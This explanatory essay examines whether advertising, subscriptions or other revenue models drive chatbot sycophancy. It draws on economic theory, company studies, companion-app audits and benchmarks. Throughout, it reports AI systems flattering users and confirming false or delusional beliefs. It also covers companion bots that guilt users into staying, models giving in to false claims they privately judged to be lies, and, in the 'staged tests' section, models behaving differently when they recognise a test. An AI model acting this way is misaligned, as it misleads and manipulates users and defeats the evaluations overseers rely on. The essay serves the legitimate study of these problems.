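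The survey covers companies that depend on advertising, such as Meta, and companies that sell no ads, such as Anthropic, so advertising is not necessary for the lean toward sycophancy. But the main results pool the companies, so they don't show whether some companies' models lean much more than others.

The lack of a trend fits the idea that companies have already found the level users prefer, but other explanations fit equally well. Preference training might keep pushing sycophancy up while developers' corrections push it down. Or companies may train on similar data and get similar results without aiming for any particular level. The survey is also a limited measure of flattery, because its messages concern economic decisions rather than quarrels or personal work, and the researchers scored the 27% of replies with no recognizable arguments as evenly balanced.

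### How newspapers could slant without advertisers

Economists have studied a similar problem in the news business. In *The Market for News* (2005), Mullainathan and Shleifer asked what newspapers would print if readers enjoyed seeing their beliefs confirmed. The newspapers in their model earn money from what readers pay, so the argument does not depend on advertising.

In the model, a reader dislikes news that contradicts their beliefs but also dislikes distortion. Suppose the evidence supports a value d, the reader believes b, and the newspaper adds a slant s, so that it prints d + s. The reader's dissatisfaction is

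χ × s² + φ × (d + s − b)²

where χ measures the dislike of distortion and φ the dislike of contradiction. The slant that minimizes the total is

s = φ / (φ + χ) × (b − d)

For example, a reader might believe that a policy will create 6,000 jobs when the evidence suggests 2,000. If the reader dislikes distortion and contradiction equally, the newspaper does best to print 4,000, halfway between the two figures. It can charge more for this story than for the accurate one.

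The formula fits the chatbot experiments in one respect. The ideal slant is above zero but below full agreement, so a seller that exceeded it would lose customers. When the user cares more about accuracy, as in a task with a bonus for the right answer, χ is larger and the ideal slant is smaller.

Competition does not remove the slant. If readers share the same belief, rival newspapers slant their stories in the same direction and compete on price. If readers disagree, the newspapers slant in different directions to serve different groups, though someone who reads both can still get a balanced picture. A chatbot can adapt its answer to each user, so it can serve every group at once, and users never see the answers other people get.

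Gentzkow and Shapiro reached a similar result in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) without assuming that anyone enjoys being agreed with. In their model, readers want accurate news but cannot tell which sources are reliable, so they judge a source partly by whether its reports seem plausible.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true. A reliable source is always right, so it will confirm the claim 80% of the time. An unreliable source is right only 60% of the time, so it will confirm the claim 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. If the reader starts with even odds that the source is reliable, the chance changes as follows:

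- **The source confirms the claim:** 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.56) ≈ 59%.
- **The source denies the claim:** 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.44) ≈ 31%.

The reader's reasoning is correct, but it lets an unreliable source improve its reputation by reporting what the reader expects. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict that this bias will be weaker when readers can find out the truth independently.

The chatbot experiments give some support to both explanations. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot because they felt understood seem to have enjoyed agreement for its own sake, as Mullainathan and Shleifer assume. Participants in the *Science* study rated the approving chatbot as more competent, as Gentzkow and Shapiro would predict. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered by researchers at Bocconi University, Stanford and Sciences Po, could help distinguish between them. Participants see a model's answers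 to questions, and the trial varies when they learn the correct answers. If they still gave high ratings to agreement they knew to be wrong, they could not be mistaking it for accuracy.

### Flattery as a way to avoid being checked

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) offers a further explanation. (Xiaoyu Cheng is not the lead author of the *Science* study.) The company it describes wants to keep its users and gets no reward for agreeing with them. The company advertises how well its model does on, for example, graduate-level mathematics, but a user with a tax question doesn't know whether the model is equally reliable on taxes. The user judges this from the answers and leaves once the model seems less reliable than advertised.

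An honest answer combines what the user already believes with the model's own evidence:

answer = user's belief + β × (evidence − user's belief)

β is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the model should give its own evidence, and it is higher for a more reliable model. Suppose a user expects a kitchen renovation to cost $50,000, and the model's evidence points to $70,000. A model as reliable as advertised, with β = 0.8, would answer $66,000, but if β is actually 0.5 on this subject, the honest answer is $60,000.

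A less reliable model's honest answers therefore tend to stay closer to what the user already believes. This is the reverse of the newspaper example, where an unreliable source contradicts readers too often. A company that wants its model to look reliable would have to move the answers further from the user's belief. If the user never checks, the formulas of Cheng and Reshidi imply that the company should multiply that distance by √(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 1.26, which turns $60,000 into about $62,600. If the user checks every answer, the company's best answer is about $60,900, which is still exaggerated. Cheng and Reshidi prove that exaggeration is always the best policy when the user checks all answers at the same rate.

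The result can change if the user checks surprising answers more often than expected ones. A check hurts the less reliable model's reputation even when its answer is honest, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. In the renovation example, checking that model would on average lower the user's belief that it is as reliable as advertised from 50% to about 43%. The company can avoid some checks by moving its answers toward what the user expects, perhaps to $57,000. That answer is sycophantic because it is closer to the user's expectation than the model's evidence justifies.

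Cheng and Reshidi prove that if surprise increases users' checking enough, every optimal policy is sycophantic for at least some answers. Sycophancy becomes more widespread when the company advertises very high reliability. It disappears when the model is almost as reliable on the user's subject as advertised, or when it knows almost nothing about that subject. The theory therefore predicts that the same model will flatter more on some subjects than on others, which explanations based on a general taste for agreement do not predict by themselves.

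This is a theory of what a company could gain, and nobody has shown that any company reasons this way. It assumes the company chooses its policy in advance, users know the policy, and they judge the evidence correctly. It also takes users' checking habits as given. But a company could arrive at this result without planning it. If it selected models by how long users stayed, and users left after catching mistakes, it could end up favoring answers users were unlikely to check.

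### What would change if users paid?

All three theories predict that sycophancy can survive a change from advertising to subscriptions, but they imply different remedies.

| Theory | Why a subscription seller would still shade answers | What would reduce the shading |
|---|---|---|
| Mullainathan and Shleifer | Users pay more for answers that confirm their beliefs | Users who care more about accuracy |
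| Gentzkow and Shapiro | Agreement makes the product look reliable, so users stay | Independent evidence about who was right |
| Cheng and Reshidi | Unsurprising answers get fewer checks, so users stay | Checking expected answers as often as surprising ones |

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, charging users directly makes the slant profitable. This challenges the belief that a product will become more honest once its users are its customers. A person who pays $20 a month may want a useful chatbot, but may also cancel if it keeps telling them they were unfair to a friend.

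In the two theories based on reputation, whether users discover mistakes matters more than who pays. A programmer quickly finds out when code does not run, whoever paid for the chatbot. Somebody who asks whether to apologize may never learn whether the advice was good, and so cannot punish the seller for flattery under either revenue model. An employer that audited a random sample of answers would remove the reason for sycophancy in Cheng and Reshidi's model, but the seller would still have a reason to exaggerate.

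Subscriptions and ads could still create different incentives. A subscriber pays the same amount however long they talk, and each extra message uses computing power that the company has to pay for. Longer conversations give an advertising business more chances to earn money, so flattery would be especially valuable to it if flattery made people talk longer.

The experiments offer little evidence that flattery makes conversations longer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people had 3.28 exchanges per discussion with the strongly sycophantic chatbot and 3.57 with the objective one. Hall and Hart's participants wrote more to the chatbot that challenged them. Flattery had a clearer effect on whether people wanted to come back, which matters to businesses that sell subscriptions as well as those that sell ads. But short study sessions are a poor guide to habits at home, where flattery might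 lengthen conversations over time.

None of these experiments measured what people would pay. A more direct test would offer the same chatbot at several levels of flattery, charge some users a monthly fee and show ads to others, and record renewals, visits and time spent. If the most profitable level of flattery were the same in both groups, revenue models would matter little for sycophancy. If it were higher in the group that saw ads, advertising would add an incentive beyond users' preference for agreement.

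## Do ad-free consumer chatbots flatter, and do their makers correct it?

If users reward agreement under any revenue model, chatbots without ads should flatter too. Claude carries no ads, ChatGPT carried none until February 2026, and some companion apps, which offer artificial friends or partners, make their money from subscriptions and in-app purchases. Claude and ChatGPT both flattered some users while they had no ads, and ad-free companion apps used guilt to keep people talking. Anthropic and OpenAI have also trained their models to flatter less, so the flattery users see depends partly on how much each company chooses to remove.

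### How often Claude flatters people who want advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in ordinary use. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users. It then used a Claude model to pick out the 37,657 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to someone they liked.

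Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the chatbot was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic's examples of sycophancy include agreeing, from only one side of the story, that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user, and calling an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself."

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations were 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 25% = 3%, out of 9%). The rate across all other subjects was about 7%. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

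Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects, and Anthropic offers this as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. It is probably a minor reason. If pushback adds 9 percentage points, an extra 6 conversations in 100 with pushback would raise the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations by only about half a point, but that rate is about 18 points higher than on other subjects. Unless pushback has a far stronger effect in relationship conversations, most of the difference must come from something else, most likely the other difficulty Anthropic mentions, that Claude gets only one side of a quarrel.

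Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, which approved of the writer in half of the Reddit posts where people had blamed the writer. Anthropic's 9% looks low by comparison, but Cheng and colleagues had chosen posts in which approval was probably wrong, while more than half of Anthropic's conversations concerned health or careers, where there is often less to flatter.

A bigger problem is that one Claude model judged the others. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models, including an older Claude, preferred sycophantic answers more often than people did. A judge with explicit criteria may do better, and Anthropic's staff checked a few of its verdicts by hand. Still, the figures are more reliable for comparing subjects than for showing how much Claude flatters in absolute terms.

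### How Anthropic trained Claude to flatter less

Anthropic focused on relationships, the topic with the most sycophantic conversations, though spirituality had a higher rate. Its researchers collected ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial scenarios around them. Claude produced two answers for each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave.

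This is close to preference training, but it uses a written standard instead of what a person likes. The mathematics of Shapira and colleagues implies that such training can reduce flattery as well as produce it.

To test the new models, Anthropic used real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had flattered someone. Users had shared these conversations by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Anthropic gave each new model the first part of a conversation as if the model had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so prefilling makes it harder for the model to stop flattering.

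Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved on subjects that the new training had not targeted. When one user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer back and forth under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

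Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement. Many things change between one model and the next, and the company had no control group, such as a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the data. The choice of test conversations may also have favored the newer model. If some of them were chosen because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, the test included that model's worst cases but not those of its successor.

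The halved rate in this test is reasonable evidence that Opus 4.7 recovers from flattery more often than the previous model did. It doesn't show that flattery in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to about 12%, because most conversations don't begin with several sycophantic replies already in place, and people who click feedback buttons may differ from other users.

### Users approved of conversations that misled them

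Anthropic's correction went against some of its users' short-term preferences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call potential for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

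Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. In the conversations that put users' beliefs at risk, Claude most often validated what they already thought, and it seldom invented facts. In some cases it answered "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them.

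The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement because of Claude, but stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

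The lower ratings partly reflect the method, because the researchers identified many of those cases by the user's expressions of regret. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. Someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain about it, so a company that trained on these ratings would reward the chatbot for misleading users. The data do not show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, since each saw only one version of the conversation.

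The team also checked whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, shared this preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model for best-of-N selection. This selection changed the share of disempowering answers very little. The reward model did not show the strong preference for them that users' clicks would suggest, but it did not discourage them either. Training for general good behavior did not remove the problem on these prompts, which may be why Anthropic later wrote training scenarios aimed specifically at sycophancy.

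The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not determine the cause. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the increase was gradual, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. A shift toward the riskiest subjects cannot be the whole explanation, because the share also rose within those subjects.

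### OpenAI makes ChatGPT cooler, then warmer

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI began to train against sycophancy directly. For GPT-5, released that August, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing published at release. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model.

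OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on real traffic and found that sycophancy became 69% less prevalent among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users. Neither group saw ads at the time. The company did not publish the starting rates, so we can't tell from these figures which group had received more flattery. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because a model trained on a sycophancy score may improve its score partly by exploiting flaws in the grading and partly by flattering less. But users also noticed a decrease in sycophancy.

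OpenAI had planned to remove GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but many users protested that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman promised to keep GPT-4o for paying customers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5 to use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often. The Decoder reported that flattery had not increased in the company's internal tests. That result depends on what the tests counted as flattery, since a chatbot that calls more questions good when the questions haven't improved is overpraising people, if only slightly.

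The protests are an imperfect measure of how much people wanted flattery, because some users had lost a familiar product overnight. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that people deserve at least several months to switch models, a complaint that would apply even if the old model hadn't flattered them.

The protests became a business problem in October 2025, when Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen," according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be more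 of a friend again. Customers could now choose a personality, such as "candid," "quirky" or "friendly."

OpenAI also tried to reduce unhealthy attachment to its chatbot. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), the company estimated that a new update had cut unsatisfactory answers to emotionally reliant users by about 80% compared with the August version of GPT-5. It had trained the model to encourage contact with other people. For example, when a user says they would rather talk to an AI than to real people, the model should reply that it wants to add to the good things people offer, not replace them.

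OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, or about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations of this kind found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. However, the clinicians often disagreed with one another, and OpenAI reports 71% to 77% agreement across its clinical reviews.

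A company can seek more daily users and still try to avoid emotional dependence, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe every evening is a daily user but is not emotionally dependent on it. But the two goals sometimes conflict. Turley's message treated the poor reception of a less validating model as a threat to growth, and one way to respond is to make the model more validating.

OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose the model each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez puts at about 100,000 people. OpenAI had used feedback from people who liked GPT-4o when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down. Some of those people tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o through the API.

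This sequence does not fit a simple version of the advertising hypothesis. GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model best known for flattery, was a paid feature from August 2025 until its retirement, which OpenAI scheduled for four days after the company began showing ads. The timing is weak evidence about the effect of ads, though, because OpenAI had announced the retirement date in January and few people still used the model. The newer models' warmth settings may also have preserved some of what GPT-4o's users liked, perhaps including some flattery, since Ibrahim and colleagues found a link between warmth and sycophancy.

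### Companion apps that plead with users to stay

Companion apps sell a relationship, so a user's attachment is closer to the product itself. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each used emotional pressure to prolong the conversation.

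| App | Shows ads | Sells premium features | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | None listed | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | None listed | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | None listed | No | 0% |

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In about a fifth, the companion implied that it would suffer if the user left. In others, it hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

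Ads are not necessary for clinging goodbyes, since Replika and Character.ai had no ads and both produced them. The three apps with ads had a higher average rate than these two, 43% against 29%, but Chai had ads and the lowest rate of the five apps that sell premium features. Five apps are too few to separate the effect of ads from differences in characters, users and models. Irvine and colleagues had earlier selected replies on Chai to increase engagement and retention, so that kind of optimization does not necessarily produce clinging goodbyes.

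Flourish had no ads or premium features, but it is also a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one. Its clean record could come from the lack of commercial pressure or from a design meant to support mental health.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some of these companies exploit the moment when a user says goodbye. Their audit is good evidence of what the apps replied, but not of why. On several apps, the researchers talked to popular fictional characters, and a model imitating a possessive lover from fiction may beg a user to stay even if nobody trained it to increase engagement.

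To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion named Jessie, built on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. They could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
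| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Every tactic increased engagement, but not because people enjoyed the conversation more. Promising one more thing kept people talking by making them curious, and anger accounted for part of the extra messages under every tactic. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations. In about three quarters of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave, and many participants stayed to be polite.

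In a later experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. The clumsier forms of emotional pressure may therefore hurt both subscription and ad-funded apps. A subscription app might lose money, and an ad-funded app would gain a few minutes of use but lose all future visits if the user left for good.

Most of these replies are not sycophancy, because a companion chatbot that makes someone feel guilty is not telling them what they want to hear. They are still relevant to the wider advertising hypothesis, which is about products that hold attention at the user's expense. They show that products without ads can do this too, but not whether ads make it more common.

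### Newer models and staged tests

Anthropic has continued to reduce sycophancy since its guidance study. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. The card qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that the company also watches for the opposite fault. A lower sycophancy score is an improvement only if the chatbot still praises work that deserves it, because disparaging good work is also inaccurate.

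Staged tests are becoming less dependable as models improve. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of that model, internal signals indicated that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32%.

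These audits cover many kinds of behavior, and cheema notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes what the model does. A model could flatter less in a staged test than in ordinary use. Measurements on real traffic, such as Anthropic's 9% and OpenAI's early trials of GPT-5, are therefore more informative than audit scores, although they too depend on the companies' own graders.

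### Do subscriptions align a company with its users?

Both companies have argued that subscriptions give them a reason to serve their users well. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, OpenAI told users, "Our goals are aligned with yours." It argued that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want it to do more and will subscribe for the long term. The company said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users finish what they came to do, though it also tracks whether they return each day, week or month.

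Anthropic makes the stronger claim that when someone asks Claude to research running shoes or compare mortgage rates, Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer." Ad funding would create an incentive to look for a chance to sell something, even in a conversation about trouble sleeping.

OpenAI's argument is strongest when people can tell whether a chatbot has helped them. The ratings that Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed suggest that some people cannot, and that they are satisfied when a chatbot has confirmed a false belief. The protests over GPT-4o suggest the same, and OpenAI responded to them by keeping the more agreeable model available to paying users.

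The record also supports part of OpenAI's claim. The company trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and worked on emotional reliance while competitors were gaining on it. A company that cared only about the length of conversations would have had little reason to do these things. But OpenAI still wanted users to return, and the October memo made return visits a target.

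Anthropic's claim is plausible for recommendations of running shoes, since no advertiser pays to influence them. It is too strong as a general account of Claude's incentives, because Anthropic also wants its subscribers to renew. Its own researchers found sycophancy in a quarter of conversations about relationships, so excluding ads is not enough to prevent flattery, though ads could still add another harmful incentive.

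### Does funding affect how much flattery a company removes?

Even if training produces the flattery, a company must decide how much to spend on removing it and how many dissatisfied users to accept. Its revenue model can affect this decision. Suppose a less flattering model drives away 2% of a company's consumer subscribers. The company loses 1.8% of its revenue if consumer subscriptions supply 90% of it, but only 0.4% if they supply 20% and business contracts supply the rest. In the second case, its business customers may also prefer the less flattering model.

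When a chatbot has no ads, a free user who leaves costs the company only a possible future subscription. With ads, every visit can earn money, so correcting flattery could cost a company with hundreds of millions of free users more if they visited less as a result. This is a reason to expect ads to slow the removal of flattery, even if they had no part in creating it.

The two companies' behavior fits this reasoning only loosely. Anthropic, which describes itself as focused on businesses and developers, chose to reduce flattery in conversations where users tend to like it. OpenAI, whose chatbot has a far larger consumer audience, made a big correction and then restored some warmth after complaints. But the companies also differ in their staff, their stated principles and their users' habits. ChatGPT's users had grown attached to an unusually flattering model, so the correction took more away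 from them. And no common test compares how much flattery remains in each product, because OpenAI and Anthropic define and grade it differently.

The October 2025 message is the most direct evidence that commercial pressure can affect corrections, because it linked a safer model's lack of appeal to competition and growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report what OpenAI's engineers changed in response. The engineers could have met the 5% goal without bringing back flattery, for example through better search or faster answers. But if they met it by making the model more validating, they undid part of the correction to reach an engagement target, before OpenAI had sold any ads.

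## Do enterprise, API and open-weight models flatter less?

Published tests don't show that enterprise, API or open-weight models flatter less than consumer chatbots. Models flatter heavily when researchers query them through an API, and some of the highest rates of flattery come from open-weight models. If the pursuit of attention causes sycophancy, these models should flatter less. A company that sells its model to employers or software firms depends less on consumers' attention than one with a popular chatbot, and a laboratory that gives its model away may earn nothing from it. But the tests cannot easily isolate the effect of funding, because developers usually sell the same model through several channels.

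### What business customers pay for

An employer that buys a chatbot for its staff gains little from long chats and may lose money if the chatbot praises a faulty sales forecast, which is a reason to expect less flattery. But managers can't check every answer, and they may judge the tool by how many of their staff use it and like it, in which case the vendor still benefits from pleasing the user.

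Users do not necessarily respond best to the most flattering replies. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people rated replies to conflicts at work and in private life, ranging from critical to effusive. Trust in the chatbot and its perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then fell. Even without advertising revenue, a vendor that wants its customers' staff to trust its product therefore has a reason to avoid both harsh criticism and gushing praise.

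Sellers of metered APIs earn more from longer answers and extra rounds of work. In this respect, metered pricing is more like advertising than like a flat subscription. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) points out that more time spent in ChatGPT raises OpenAI's costs.

Compliments add little revenue. At $10 per million words, adding a 20-word compliment to each of a million answers earns $200. Wrongly agreeing with a customer could earn more if it sends a project in the wrong direction and the model has to redo the work, but customers see the bill and can switch to a rival. A developer's blog post, *Focus is the Main Feature*, calls Claude Opus 5 "extremely chatty" but notes that Anthropic released a concise output style. This single complaint is weak evidence that Anthropic makes its models wordy to sell more text, and the concise style is evidence against it.

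An API customer may run a consumer app. A companion app that uses another company's model through an API has the same interest in keeping users' attention as one that trains its own, so charging by usage does not guarantee that either the model provider or the app company is indifferent to engagement.

It is also unclear how much commercial incentives influence the people who train models. Lambert spoke to leading trainers at several laboratories and reports that user retention wasn't "remotely on their radar." That is secondhand evidence from May 2025. OpenAI also used return rates to choose HH, so retention can matter at release even if trainers ignore it.

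These arguments are predictions about what sellers might do. The studies below are staged tests, and none recorded how a chatbot behaved under an employer's contract.

### What tests through an API find

Most research on sycophancy leaves out the consumer app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through an API. Researchers who use an API can usually avoid the app's standing instructions, its memory of earlier chats and any ads, so the sycophancy they find doesn't depend on those features.

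Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on the *ELEPHANT* benchmark through APIs, a developer console or their own computers. The first two measures in the table below show how much more often a model emotionally validated the user than people did. One covers general requests for advice, and the other Reddit posts where the forum had blamed the writer.

The last measure uses pairs of posts that describe the same quarrel from opposite sides. In one pair, a 15-year-old writes angrily about their mother going out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other post the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. If a model's replies find neither writer in the wrong, the model is favoring whoever asks.

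| Developer | Main funding in 2025 | Models | Validation, general advice | Validation, writer at fault | Clears both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertising | Gemini 1.5 Flash | +52 points | −1 | 15% |
| Meta | Advertising | Three Llama models | +56 to +59 | +51 to +59 | 56% to 68% |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, business customers and investors | GPT-4o | +56 | +76 | 40% |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, business customers and investors | GPT-5 | +44 | +45 | 22% |
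| Anthropic | Business customers, subscriptions and investors | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +54 | +45 | 15% |
| Mistral AI | Business customers and investors | Two Mistral models | +47 to +49 | +47 to +58 | 49% to 67% |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud services | Qwen 2.5 7B | +29 | +71 | 62% |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund and API fees | DeepSeek-V3 | +51 | +43 | 65% |

The last column is weak evidence for the advertising hypothesis. The four models from Google and Meta cleared both sides in about half of the pairs on average, compared with about a quarter for the three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google's model tied for the lowest rate, and Meta sells its ads on Facebook and Instagram, while anyone can download Llama and run it without ads. Mistral and DeepSeek do not depend on advertising, yet their models cleared both sides about as often as Meta's.

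Whether a developer releases the weights predicts this score better than its revenue model does. The seven open-weight models averaged 62%, compared with 23% for the four closed ones. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because Cheng, Yu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size among the Llama or Mistral models. Developers of closed models may have put more work into correcting sycophancy, but the test cannot show whether they did. The gap disappears for general advice, where both groups validated users about 50 percentage points more often than people did.

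### Why newer rankings disagree

More recent tests produce different rankings. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a stubborn, mistaken user who argues for up to 25 turns. One such user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user on the twelfth turn, even though it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie.

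The study also includes questions based on a stereotype. The table shows how often each model eventually endorsed the user's claim. The percentages for false factual claims are calculated from the published results and exclude questions on which the model did not initially state the correct position.

| Model | Gave in on a false factual claim | Gave in on a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 62% |
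| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91% | 55% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 84% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 20% |

Google's model now has the highest rate, but DeepSeek's is close behind, and the lowest is from OpenAI, which had been selling ads for months when the study appeared. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have biased its own score. The length of the argument also affects the results. GPT-5.6 Terra never endorsed a stereotype within five turns, so a test that short would have found no problem.

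Other tests rank the companies differently again. On questions that include images, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 were the least sycophantic of five models and Mistral Small 4 the most. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave more praise than the user's contribution and expected ability deserved. This happened in 12% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15% from GPT-5.4, 29% from Qwen3 30B and 32% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

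These studies tested different models from the same companies and defined sycophancy differently, so their rankings may not agree. Google can rank at either end depending on the test and the model, so a ranking by funding source based on any one study would be unreliable.

Sycophancy also changes within a company whose main funding stays the same. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored three generations of Gemini for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, but sycophancy rose sharply in the generation between them. Google depended on advertising throughout. On ELEPHANT, GPT-4o told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault in 40% of cases, compared with 22% for GPT-5. ChatGPT had no ads when either model came out.

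### Models with no chatbot revenue to protect

The Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit that makes OLMo and Tülu, has no chatbot revenue to lose if users dislike a blunt answer. Yet Yang and colleagues found high social sycophancy in the finished versions of both models. Olmo 3 also usually gave in to false factual claims in the SPINE test, but its score isn't directly comparable with the commercial models' because Tang and colleagues let it see only the ten most recent turns.

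This is good evidence that a developer doesn't need to sell ads or subscriptions for its model to flatter. Revenue may still have had an indirect influence, because commercial models generated many of the training examples and may have passed on habits meant to please customers.

### How much the task matters

The same model can flatter at different rates in a work tool and a consumer chatbot because people ask them different questions. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 0.3% of answers about chemistry, 1.3% about economics and 41.9% about moral problems. In one case, a user posing as a therapist gave a shallow argument for being a physician, and Claude called it an answer that "most people would not arrive at naturally."

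Suppose a model overpraises users in 42% of moral discussions and 1% of technical ones:

- **Business channel, 5% moral discussions:** 0.05 × 42% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 3%.
- **Consumer channel, 30% moral discussions:** 0.30 × 42% + 0.70 × 1% ≈ 13%.

The consumer channel shows four times as much flattery, although the model behaves identically in both channels. A comparison of real conversations would have to match the subjects before it could provide any evidence of the revenue model's effect.

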